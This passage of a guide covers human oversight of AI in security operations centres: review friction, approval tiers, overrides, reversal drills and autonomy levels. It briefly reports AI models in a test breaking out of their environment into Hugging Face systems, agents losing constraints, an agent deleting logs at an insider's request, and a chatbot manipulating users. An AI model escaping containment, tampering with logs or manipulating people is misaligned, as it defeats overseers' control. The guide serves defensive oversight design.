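The figure also needs a threshold beside it, because an analyst may not know whether a 13% chance of an attack is high enough to act on. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose to show analysts a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation based on the cost of each kind of error. The AI recommends escalation when the chance of an attack is at least:

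threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The miscalibration in the table then changes the decision. A benign verdict with 95% stated confidence implies a 5% chance of an attack, so the SOC would close the alert. The observed accuracy implies a 13% chance, so the SOC should escalate it.

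Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the proposal on a public dataset of network traffic with two simple classifiers. The better classifier missed 77 attacks, down from 27,400 under an ordinary 50% threshold, while its false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. The other missed 2,286 attacks, down from 23,693, and its false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396.

This test simulated analysts with fixed rules instead of using people. Each rule escalated every alert above a set score: 50% for the basic screen, 70% for a screen with raw confidence figures and about 9% for the proposed one. Lowering the threshold can never increase missed attacks, so the results are almost no evidence of how a display affects people. The uncertainty label had no effect because it makes the system escalate alerts with a probability between 45% and 55%, all of which the 9% threshold already escalates.

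The paper also describes a study of 40 people, 25 of them students and 15 practitioners, but Chowdhury and Tanvir state that they have left it for future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval. They report no results, although some of the description is in the past tense, as if recruitment had taken place. Their idea of showing the threshold next to the probability is sensible, but nobody has yet tested it on analysts.

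A SOC that adopts the idea has to calibrate the AI on its own alerts, because the probability that an alert is an attack depends on the base rate. Suppose half the alerts in the test data are attacks and the AI gives one alert a 90% chance of being an attack, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of the SOC's alerts are attacks and they otherwise look like those in the test data, the odds for the same alert are 9 × (1 ÷ 99), or about 0.09. This is a chance of about 8%, just below the threshold.

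### Rewriting a benign rationale

An invented explanation in the style of the benign one that Bono reprints might be:

"This email is a benign, routine Microsoft 365 storage notice. Its branding and tone are consistent with legitimate service messages, and no signs of phishing were found."

The same verdict, written as a handoff note, would give the analyst specific things to check:

| Field | Note |
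|---|---|
| Claim | Benign. A genuine Microsoft 365 notice that the recipient's mailbox is nearly full. |
| Supporting records | The logo and wording match 14 earlier notices from Microsoft (linked). The email passed sender authentication (header linked). |
| Evidence against | The earlier notices came from Microsoft's own domain. This one came from a domain that had never written to the company before (mail log linked). |
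| Empty searches | The link was not on either of two lists of known phishing sites at 10:05. Such lists often lack new sites. |
| Unavailable sources | The isolated test browser timed out, so the AI has not seen the page behind the link. |
| Leading alternative | A phishing email that copies a Microsoft notice to collect passwords. The page behind the link would probably settle it. |
| Confidence | Stated: 95%. Observed: 261 of 300 similar verdicts were correct (87%). |
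| Decision and deadline | Close or escalate by 10:30. The recipient has not clicked the link, and the email stays in the inbox until an analyst decides. |

Sender authentication confirms that an email came from the domain in its address, but an attacker can register a domain and pass. The unfamiliar sender and the unseen page are good reasons to doubt the verdict, and the analyst can find both within a minute. The short version accurately describes the branding but hides both reasons.

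If the AI had not compared the sender with earlier notices, the note's field for contrary evidence might have read "none found". A SOC can reduce this risk with a fixed list of checks for each type of alert. For a reported email, the list would cover the sender, links, attachments and other recipients, and the software would mark any check the AI had not run.

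## Designing the review step so that analysts judge before they accept

An analyst can click Accept without reading the handoff note, even when it includes the one record that proves the AI wrong. Designers can make this less likely by adding friction, meaning a step the analyst must complete before the decision counts. Friction takes time even on alerts where the AI is right, so a SOC has to decide which steps to use and which alerts get them.

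### The first experiment on cognitive forcing with AI

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", known as cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt a hasty first guess. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied these functions to decisions made with AI. They recruited 199 participants online and showed them pictures of meals. Participants chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut the most carbohydrates. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove.

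Some participants worked without AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The rest used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then update their answer, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
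| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, though they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. It didn't improve overall accuracy, so it must have lowered accuracy somewhat where the AI was right. The published averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% there. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions in this experiment.

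If these rates carried over, forcing would raise overall accuracy only where the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. A SOC's benign verdicts should be wrong far less often than that, so the argument for using forcing on them depends on a missed attack doing much more harm than a false alarm.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences were significant only among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking. These people also seem to have benefited most from the designs. When the AI was wrong, the share who got the whole swap right rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% among everyone else. But the two groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 percentage points) on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, so it is uncertain whether one group benefited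 more.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a SOC can't use the experiment to choose among them. The participants were also online workers with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weaker or absent when experts worked on their own kind of task. Microsoft's phishing trial is a reason not to rely on this finding, because its participants were professional analysts doing familiar work.

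### Seven kinds of friction

The table compares the main options. The times are rough planning figures and the workarounds are predictions, since none of the experiments measured them.

| Friction | Steps on screen | Extra time | Likely workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | The analyst reads the evidence and records a judgment. The AI's verdict then appears, and the analyst keeps or changes the answer. | 40 seconds | Entering any answer, then copying the verdict |
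| Verdict on request | The evidence appears with a "Show verdict" button. | A few seconds | Clicking the button on every alert before reading |
| Delay | The verdict appears after a countdown. | 30 seconds | Working in another window until it ends |
| Required reason | The analyst types a reason before saving the decision. | 30 seconds | Pasting the same sentence each time |
| Required look | The decision buttons unlock after the analyst opens a named record. | 15 seconds | Opening the record and closing it unread |
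| Question about the verdict | The analyst identifies what would make the verdict wrong. | 40 seconds | Picking the first option |
| Second reviewer | A second analyst judges the alert separately. | A full second review | Asking the first analyst for the answer |

The estimate of 40 seconds for judging first is based on Microsoft's trial. Analysts who saw no verdicts took about 36 seconds longer per email than analysts who saw benign verdicts, and comparing the analyst's answer with the AI's would add a few more seconds.

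### Judgment first, verdict second

Judging first keeps the AI's answer from influencing the analyst's initial opinion. In the earlier example of the fake backup script, the analyst would see the missing signature and the outside address, press "Malicious", and only then see the AI's answer, "Benign, 94% confidence", and have a reason to look again because the two disagree.

People tend to stick with their first answer, as many did in the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, where everyone judged before receiving advice. Showing only the AI's conclusion after a disagreement encourages this. The review screen should show the records that support each side, and ask for the same input whether the analyst keeps the first answer or changes it.

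Showing the verdict only on request takes less effort but is easier to bypass. The assistant in the university SOC studied by Banstola and colleagues worked roughly this way, since analysts decided whether to use it. Before it went live, they were told about its limitations and asked to treat its output as decision support. They still accepted all of its benign verdicts, though they may have been right to do so. Analysts may also use the assistant too little if they have to click a button to see its verdict.

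Hiding the AI's verdict on only some alerts can also lead analysts to miss threats. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some predictions from clinicians helped overall but increased false negatives. An analyst might likewise take a missing verdict to mean that the AI found nothing. If the AI has reached a verdict, the screen should show that it will appear after the analyst answers.

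A delay is the hardest of these options to recommend for a SOC. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own hypothesis while they waited, but an analyst with a long queue can spend a 30-second wait on other work. Asking the analyst to judge first takes about as long and leaves a record of what they thought.

### Written reasons and questions

Requiring people to write may not make them think harder about the right thing. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them towards particular choices, for example by flattering them or favoring a brand. Without protection, they followed 71.7% of its recommendations. A warning shown at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written reply, the rate did not differ significantly from the rate without protection.

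The paper hypothesizes that writing may take attention away from examining the message. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. It also tested resistance to persuasion, which differs from checking an alert. The result is still a reason to doubt that a compulsory text box helps. A SOC that wants a reason on record could ask the analyst to select the log entry they based their decision on, which takes less time than typing and is more useful to a colleague than a pasted sentence.

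Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of question in an online experiment with 214 people. Participants reviewed five pieces of writing by an AI, each with the plan behind it. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the text. After giving a first opinion, participants did one of four things:

- The assumptions group chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted.
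- The what-if group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both questions.
- The control group clicked "Proceed".

The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and the what-if group most often, a significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, nor did the group that answered both questions. The result therefore shows that the assumptions question worked better than the what-if question, but not that either worked better than no question.

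A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw results. The assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy, but this analysis gives it lower odds of an accurate answer than the control group. It also exactly reverses the ranking of all four groups and the finding about which tasks were harder. One explanation is that the analysis counted accurate answers as inaccurate and vice versa. If so, it would favor the assumptions question over no question, but the paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

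Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but answering both produced no measurable improvement over answering one. In separate interviews with 12 people, one said the what-if question had interrupted their thinking.

The assumptions question would be easy to adapt to a benign phishing verdict. The screen might show the question "Which of these does the verdict assume?" with the option "The sender's domain belongs to Microsoft" and an incorrect one. Ghosh and colleagues also included an incorrect option, which makes the question harder to answer without reading. Identifying the assumption doesn't establish whether it is true, so the analyst should then have to check it.

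*AI Watchdog* cites a study in which forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions, and *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, notes that some studies found forcing made automation bias worse. None of the forcing experiments described here involved SOC analysts, so a SOC should treat any of these steps as a trial.

### A named record, or a second analyst

The most direct way to get a particular fact in front of analysts is to require them to view it before they accept. For the backup script, the Accept button would stay locked until the result of the signature check was on screen. The evidence for this is indirect. Ndichu and colleagues report consistent findings from several SOC studies that a clear structure for investigations and modest process changes make analysts more consistent and improve outcomes, but those findings don't show what a locked button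 adds.

An analyst can open a record without reading it, so the screen could ask for a value from the record, such as the domain that sent the email. Displaying the record beside the verdict is often better. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats forcing as a change in how much effort thinking takes, which suggests the simpler approach of making the check so quick that skipping it saves almost no time.

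A second reviewer costs the most and helps only if the two analysts judge independently. Suppose each would miss 17% of wrongly labeled attacks without seeing the AI's verdict, as the control group did in Microsoft's trial. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only about 3%. In practice, a second analyst is more likely to miss an attack that the first one missed, and seeing the AI's verdict may bias both in the same direction.

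Escalating whenever either reviewer objects also increases false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 35% of harmless emails, at least one will object to about 58%. Second review therefore suits a few decisions where a mistake would do serious harm. The first analyst shouldn't know which alerts will get a second review, or they may leave the checking to their colleague.

### Disagreeing should be as easy as agreeing

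Many review screens accidentally put friction in the wrong place by letting analysts accept a verdict with one click but making them open a form to reject it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which people corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took extra effort.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran that experiment with 2,784 online workers. For each of ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, the workers had to decide whether a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted was correct. To reject a figure, some workers only had to click once, while others also had to enter the right value. Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

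Workers who had to enter a value let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). The difference in accuracy disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The Safety Report mentions only the errors they let through.

In signal detection theory, the extra effort seems to have shifted the workers' criterion towards accepting, with little change in their ability to recognize errors. A SOC may want to change its analysts' criterion, but it should do so openly by setting a threshold for escalation. A long form shifts the criterion by accident, and when the verdict is benign, the shift is towards missing more attacks.

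Disagreeing should therefore take no more clicks than agreeing. The first screen can offer "Malicious" and "Benign" with one key for each, and if it asks for a reason or record, it should do so for both answers. Escalating an alert will always create more work than closing it, but the analyst who escalates it doesn't have to do that work immediately. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI is right and another make the corrections. In a SOC, the AI could draft the escalation and a colleague could take over the case.

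A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, so SOCs shouldn't expect rewards to fix a badly designed screen. Workers caught 82% of the planted spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Friction can make analysts look at a record, but they can still miss errors if they don't understand what the record means.

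### Which alerts should have friction

An extra step is worthwhile when the additional attacks it catches are worth more than the time it takes and the false alarms it adds. This extends the earlier rule for deciding whether to review an alert at all:

p × Δr × M > T + (1 − p) × Δf × A

As before, p is the chance that the alert is an attack, M is the loss from a missed attack, and A is the cost of a false alarm. The extra step costs T, raises the chance of catching an attack by Δr, and raises the chance of a false alarm by Δf.

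Microsoft's trial gives rough values for judging first on a benign verdict. Analysts who saw no verdicts caught 29 percentage points more of the wrongly labeled attacks and raised false alarms on 21 percentage points more of the harmless emails. Both effects would probably be smaller if analysts saw the verdict afterwards and could change their answer. With a 40-second step and 15 minutes for each false alarm, the results are:

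- If a benign verdict has a 2.5% chance of hiding an attack, the step is worthwhile when a missed attack costs more than about 8.6 hours of work.
- If the chance is 20%, the step is worthwhile when a missed attack costs more than about 55 minutes.

The cost of an error also depends on whether anyone can still undo it. A wrong escalation wastes time, but the next analyst can correct it. A wrong closure usually stands, because nobody looks at the alert again. This leads to different steps for different verdicts:

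| Verdict and situation | Review step |
|---|---|
| Benign, on an unimportant machine, with no gaps in the evidence | One click, or auto-closure |
| Benign, on a critical machine or with an important source unavailable | Judge first |
| Malicious, where accepting only opens an investigation | One click |
| Malicious, where accepting leads to a disruptive action | Required look at the main supporting record, before the separate approval step |

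Software should apply the rule automatically, because an analyst who is already inclined to accept a verdict is unlikely to volunteer for extra checking. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where a model predicts that it will substantially improve the decision. They say the prediction should account for the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. A SOC can start with the AI's uncertainty, without measuring analysts' need for cognition.

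### A friction budget for one shift

Suppose an analyst has six and a half hours in a shift to review 200 benign verdicts, five of which are wrong. At 1.8 minutes each, the reviews take six hours. The remaining 30 minutes are enough to add a 40-second step to at most 45 alerts.

The table uses the rates from Microsoft's trial. It assumes that analysts who judge first perform like those who saw no verdicts, and that they stay equally careful throughout the shift.

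| Where the 40-second step applies | Time needed | Alerts reviewed in the shift | Attacks caught (of 5) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 6 h | 200 | 2.7 | 27 |
| All 200 alerts | 8 h 13 min | 158 | 3.3 | 54 |
| A random 5% | 6 h 7 min | 200 | 2.8 | 29 |
| A selected 5% that includes two of the five attacks | 6 h 7 min | 200 | 3.3 | 29 |

Using the step on all 200 alerts adds two hours and 13 minutes, so the analyst leaves 42 alerts unreviewed. Even so, the analyst catches more attacks than without the step. But false alarms double, and colleagues would need nearly seven hours to investigate the extra 27.

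Applying the step to ten well-chosen alerts takes less than seven minutes and catches as many attacks as applying it to every alert. The benefit depends almost entirely on which alerts are chosen. Applying it to a random 5% would catch about one extra attack every 14 shifts, which might be useful for measuring the AI but does little to protect the organization. To match the result for all alerts, the chosen 5% has to contain about 40% of the AI's wrong benign verdicts. A SOC can use past errors to check whether its selection rule comes close to that share.

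The estimate for all alerts is also optimistic, because few people would answer the same prompt 200 times in a shift with equal care. Using the step rarely should help analysts keep noticing it, although the experiments were too short to show how quickly people get used to it.

### Shortcuts and targets that undo the design

Analysts need ways to work quickly, and some of them bypass the review step altogether. Designers should check four features in particular.

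An analyst who selects 40 alerts and clicks "Close all" closes them without judging each one. This is reasonable for alerts from a known test scanner, but risky for alerts that share only a benign verdict. The software should allow bulk closure only for alerts with the same documented cause, and exclude any that require an extra step. It can also show the analyst the alert that fits the group worst.

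If the screen preselects Accept, an analyst can accept the AI's recommendation just by pressing Enter out of habit. The screen should preselect neither answer, and the alert should stay open if the analyst closes the window or runs out of time.

A single-key shortcut that accepts the verdict and opens the next alert makes agreeing much faster than disagreeing, even if the on-screen buttons are equally prominent. Accepting and rejecting the verdict need to take the same number of keystrokes. The shortcuts should stay inactive until the evidence has loaded, and a short undo period would help analysts correct slips.

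**Speed targets.** In the example shift, an ordinary review takes 1.8 minutes and one with the extra step takes about 2.5. A target of two minutes per alert would penalize analysts for following the procedure on the alerts where the SOC wants more care. Time pressure may also make analysts rely more on the AI, as it did with the pathologists who worked with a countdown.

The SOC can exclude alerts that have an extra step from its speed figures and instead track how long urgent alerts wait in the queue. A minimum time per alert would be a poor substitute, because an analyst can let the time pass without reading. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the total time people spent on the task barely correlated with their accuracy, although a positive link appeared after adjusting for other factors.

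Managers should also avoid setting a target for how often analysts agree with the AI. The easiest way to meet it is to accept every verdict, and even a careful analyst would have a reason to keep quiet about a doubtful one.

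## Approving, overriding and reversing response actions

Response actions, such as isolating a machine, disabling an account, blocking an address or deleting mail, change systems that other people are using, whereas a verdict changes only what the SOC believes about an alert. Designers have to decide which response actions the AI may take alone and how people can stop or undo the wrong ones.

### Wrong actions and late ones

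Isolating a payroll server stops payroll whether or not an attacker is on it. An attacker who learns that a SOC disables accounts automatically could lock out its staff by faking suspicious sign-ins.

Waiting to respond also does harm. At NCSA, the attacker kept using the server until an analyst disconnected it. According to SecurityBrief UK, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) believes that machine-speed attacks increasingly strain human-led security operations.

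Asking for approval makes sense when it prevents more harm than the wait causes. Leaving aside the approver's time and any necessary actions they refuse, the AI should act without asking when:

p × D × t > (1 − p) × s × W

Here p is the chance that the activity is an attack, D is the damage an attacker does per hour, and t is the number of hours approval takes. W is the damage done by acting against harmless activity, and s is the share of those wrong actions that the approver would stop.

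Suppose p is 0.6, an attacker does damage worth 30 hours of work every hour, and approvers stop 80% of wrong actions. During the day, approval takes 20 minutes, so the wait adds an average of 6 hours of work (0.6 × 30 × ⅓).

- Wrongly isolating a laptop costs 4 hours of work. Approval would save only 1.3 hours on average, so the AI should act.
- Wrongly isolating a server that 200 people use costs 100 hours. Approval would save 32 hours, so the AI should ask.
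- If the only approver is asleep and will answer in four hours, the wait costs 72 hours, and acting is better even on the server.

The right amount of autonomy for an AI system can depend on whether someone is available to approve its actions. To prepare for times when no approver is on shift, a SOC can keep one on call or prepare a less disruptive action for the AI to take while it waits for approval.

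### Assigning actions to tiers

Nobody can estimate these quantities afresh for every alert, so a SOC should assign each type of action to a tier in advance:

- **Automatic execution:** the software acts and records what it did.
- **Execution with a period for reversal:** the software acts at once and notifies an analyst, who has a set time, such as 15 minutes, to confirm or undo the action. If nobody responds, the action stays in place and the software calls someone else.
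- **Prior approval:** the software waits for a person.

The assignments below are a proposal for a typical company. A service account is one that software uses to run its jobs.

| Action | Way back | Systems affected | Cost of delay | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address for an hour | Ends by itself | Usually few | High during an attack | Automatic |
| Move an email from one mailbox to quarantine | Restore it | One mailbox | High until the recipient opens it | Automatic |
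| Move an email from every mailbox to quarantine | Restore it, though some people may have needed it | Possibly thousands of mailboxes | High | Period for reversal |
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Reconnect it in minutes | One | High | Period for reversal |
| Disable an ordinary user's account | Re-enable it in minutes | One person's access | High | Period for reversal |
| Disable an administrator's or service account | Re-enable it and repair interrupted jobs | Many | High | Prior approval |
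| Isolate a production server | Reconnect it and perhaps restart other services | Many | High | Prior approval |
| Permanently delete mail, files or logs | A backup, if one exists | Varies | Usually low | Prior approval |

Official guidance supports most of this. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, advises organizations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It calls for human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as for system resets or the deletion of critical records. Its criteria leave out the harm that delay could cause, perhaps because the guidance covers AI agents in general, and most agents don't work against an attacker.

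The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises security teams to limit autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible, and to require human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". The approval rule can hardly be meant literally, since it would then cover even a one-hour block, which changes the state of a firewall, and the same document expects AI to run several response playbooks (prepared sequences of actions) at machine speed. A period for reversal is one way to reconcile human approval with that speed, because a person still decides on each action but the response doesn't have to wait.

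The joint guidance is stricter in recommending agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A cautious SOC could read this as ruling out letting an AI agent disable anyone's account.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want system designers or operators, not the AI, to decide when an action needs approval. Ordinary software should therefore look up the action's tier, using the company's inventory to determine how important a machine is. If the software relied on the AI's description, an AI that mistook a server for a laptop could isolate the server without approval.

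The software should also limit how many actions the AI can take without approval. Otherwise, an AI that isolates laptops one at a time could shut down a whole office, so a SOC might require approval for any isolation after the fifth in an hour.

### The approval request

Suppose that at 02:51 a finance manager's account signs in from a country where it has never been used, and three minutes later it starts forwarding emails about invoices to an outside address. The AI proposes to disable the account. The request to the analyst on call might look like this:

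| Field | Request, sent at 03:00 |
|---|---|
| Action and scope | Disable this one account. No change to other accounts or to the manager's laptop. |
| Expected disruption | The manager loses access to email and files. An old scheduled job that sends the payroll to the bank at 06:00 also runs under this account and would fail. |
| Way back | Any analyst can re-enable the account in five minutes. The payroll team would have to restart the job by hand. Last tested three weeks ago. |
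| Evidence | For: the sign-in and the forwarding rule (records linked). Against: the manager's calendar shows a trip abroad this week. |
| If nobody answers by 03:10 | The software ends the account's open sessions, blocks new sign-ins and turns off the forwarding. The payroll job keeps running. The software then phones the second analyst on call. |

When an analyst is asked to approve an action against an account, the request should list what depends on that account, such as a payroll job. Without this list, the analyst might approve a sensible response to the attack and delay everyone's wages. The list should come from the company's records because the AI may not have this information.

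An approval must apply only to the action in the request. The joint guidance warns about systems that check permissions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. In a SOC, an approval should expire after a few minutes, and the software should cancel it if the target or scope changes.

An approval request also needs to list each action on its own line. The agencies describe a malicious insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. An analyst who skims a combined request could approve the log cleanup along with the patch.

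An instruction telling the AI to wait for approval is not enough. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports an NCSC warning that an agent can lose important constraints during a long task, when the system compresses its earlier context. Technical controls are more reliable, and for high-impact actions the joint guidance recommends giving the agent credentials only when it needs them. In this example, the AI could not disable the account until the analyst approved.

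### When nobody answers

Suppose both on-call analysts sleep through their calls, and the day shift starts at 07:00. The AI estimates a 70% chance of a takeover. The table compares three defaults, using invented losses measured in hours of work.

| Default | Loss if it is an attacker | Loss if the manager is traveling | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 (four hours in the mailbox) | 0 | 140 |
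| Disable the account | 100 (late payroll) | 102 (late payroll and a locked-out manager) | 101 |
| End sessions, block sign-ins and stop forwarding | 20 (the attacker may have another way in) | 2 (a locked-out manager) | 15 |

The smaller step is the best default here, and it is better than doing nothing whenever the chance of a takeover is above about 1%. It is better than disabling the account only because of the payroll job. If an ordinary account with no such job were disabled, the manager would lose at most two hours. Disabling would then be the best choice, so the tier table allows it without prior approval.

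Doing nothing is the right default when an action is irreversible and can wait. If the SOC has already isolated a machine, for example, wiping it an hour sooner gains little and may destroy evidence.

The joint guidance recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person when uncertain. This is safe for most agents because stopping leaves things as they were, but in a SOC it may leave an attacker inside the network. A small, reversible step limits the damage from either acting on a false alarm or failing to stop a real attack, while the agent keeps trying to reach someone.

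When nobody answers an approval request, the log should record "no answer" rather than "approved". Otherwise, the SOC can't tell how many actions a person considered. It also needs to know how often requests go unanswered at night, because attackers can choose when to attack.

Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running agents during office hours at first and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is sensible for testing, but it delays automation at night, when approval is slowest and automatic action would help the SOC most. Until agents run at night, the SOC needs either a person on duty or a small set of well-tested automated steps.

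### Four ways to override the AI

An override can come before, during or after an action. Each kind needs its own authority and its own test.

| Function | Who holds the authority | How fast it must work | What the log records | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | The analyst who receives the request | Before the timeout | The request, the evidence on screen and the reason | Propose isolating the wrong test machine, reject the request and confirm that the machine stays online |
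| Modify | The same analyst for a narrower action; the approver for the higher tier if the change widens it | Before the timeout | The original and the changed action | Change "disable account" to "end sessions" and confirm that only the sessions end |
| Stop while running | Any analyst on duty, without asking anyone | Seconds | Who stopped it, which steps had finished and which had not | Start an action on 20 test machines, stop it after five and count how many more it affects |
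| Reverse afterwards | The analyst on duty for actions that needed no approval; the original approver or their deputy for the rest | Minutes for a laptop or account; a target set in advance for a server | Who reversed it, why, and what failed to come back | Isolate and restore a spare machine, and time how long it takes until someone can work on it |

Rejecting and modifying an action depend mostly on screen design, but either can fail in the underlying system. If the response tool has already queued the action, clicking Reject may change the record without stopping the action, so the drill checks the machine itself.

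Stopping an AI partway through a response is harder, because it can leave the network in a state nobody planned. If someone halts the AI after it has changed three of eight firewalls, the software must list the changes it has finished. According to Turner, the NCSC's interim advice is that halting an agent may require restricting its network access and cutting its connection to the underlying model, as well as ending its process.

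The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported in July that, during a test at OpenAI, AI models exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software, left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. This was not ordinary use, because OpenAI had intentionally left off safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The incident is still a good reason to keep the stop control on a system that the agent can't reach.

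Analysts should be careful when reversing an action, because undoing a correct one lets the attacker back in. An attacker who controls the finance manager's mailbox could email the SOC and ask it to restore the account. The analyst should therefore confirm the request through another channel, such as a known phone number. Some recovery actions are also risky, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval for irreversible ones, such as rolling back data.

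An agent must not be able to edit the record of approvals, overrides and reversals. The joint guidance recommends denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. A SOC should also run each drill with the AI switched off, since analysts may need to restore a machine when the AI has failed.

### Blame for overrides and blame for approvals

If a manager investigates analysts only when they reject an action that turns out to have been necessary, analysts can avoid investigation by approving everything, and the review turns into rubber-stamping. Refusing becomes the safe choice if the manager investigates only the approvals that cause outages, and this gives attackers more time.

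The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving priority to reviewing high-risk incidents, including those in which human reviewers denied an action. Such reviews can reveal what the AI gets wrong. But the advice could unintentionally pressure analysts to approve actions if a SOC examines only denials, because they will learn that approving attracts less attention. The SOC should examine a random sample of approvals in the same way.

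Both kinds of review should assess whether the decision was reasonable given the request, the evidence and the time available. Isolating a server on strong evidence is a good decision even if the activity turns out to be harmless, but approving an isolation after two seconds is not, even if the isolation was correct.

The cyber defense guidance leaves accountability for outcomes with the human defender. If this means whoever pressed Approve at 03:06, that person takes the blame for a request that didn't mention the payroll job. It would be fairer to hold the analyst responsible for checking what the request showed, and the manager who assigned the tiers responsible for what the AI does without approval. Turner reports that the NCSC recommends naming the individuals or groups responsible for an agent's activity in higher-risk uses. A SOC should name them before the agent goes live, because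 after an outage everyone has a reason to blame someone else.

### Five levels of autonomy

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose a more formal way to set autonomy. They adapt the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars and give each level a range of scores:

| Level | Score | Example of response |
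|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | Analysts block addresses and isolate machines by hand |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | The AI recommends quarantining a file, and an analyst decides |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | The AI starts a response but waits for approval before isolating a critical server |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | The AI removes phishing emails and isolates machines, while analysts supervise |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | The AI contains ransomware and starts recovery, and analysts audit it periodically |

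The score comes from this formula:

autonomy = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

Complexity, risk and trust each range from 0 to 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Trust is a weighted average of how well the AI explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is.

The levels are a useful vocabulary, and Mohsin and colleagues rightly apply them to tasks rather than to a whole product. The formula is a poor guide to approvals, though, because enough trust cancels out any amount of risk. For example, isolating a production server might have a complexity of 0.5 and the maximum risk of 1, with both weights at 0.5. If trust is 0.5, the score is about 0.63, which falls in a gap between Levels 2 and 3. If trust rises to 0.9, the score is about 0.93, and the AI may isolate the server at Level 4 with only periodic audits, even though a mistake would do as much damage as before.

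The formula leaves out reversibility and the harm caused by delay. Explanations can also raise the trust score, but a persuasive explanation can accompany a wrong verdict. Mohsin and colleagues define human involvement as 1 minus autonomy, so their framework can't describe an action that the AI takes alone and an analyst then checks carefully, which is how the reversal period works.

AI-Avatar, an assistant built on ChatGPT, illustrates the framework in a simulated cyber range, a practice network for attack exercises. The reported results are less work for analysts and better coordination. But a simulation can't measure the harm a wrong action would do to a working organization, which matters most in setting the level.

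A SOC can keep the levels but replace the formula with a maximum level for each action. Good performance could then move isolating laptops from Level 2 to Level 3, but isolating the payroll server would stay at Level 2 no matter how much analysts trusted the AI.

### Raising and lowering autonomy

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* gives the NCSC's minimum for any deployment: an organization must be able to understand, monitor and contain what the agent does. Beyond that, a SOC should raise autonomy for one action on one type of machine at a time. Reasonable conditions are:

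- Analysts have independently checked at least 300 of the AI's proposals for that action and found none wrong. If the cases are independent, the true error rate is then probably below 1%.
- Recent drills for stopping and reversing the action met their time targets.
- Tests show that analysts' approvals reflect real checking.
- A named manager accepts responsibility for the new tier.

A high approval rate doesn't show that these conditions are met. If analysts approve 99% of proposals, the AI may be excellent, or the analysts may be approving them without reading them.

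Lowering autonomy should be much easier than raising it. Any analyst on duty should be able to make an action require prior approval again immediately, but only a manager should be able to restore its autonomy. The software should automatically return actions to prior approval after a failed drill, the loss of an important log source, an unusual burst of actions or a sign that someone has manipulated the AI. A new version of the model should not get the old version's autonomy until it has passed the same tests.

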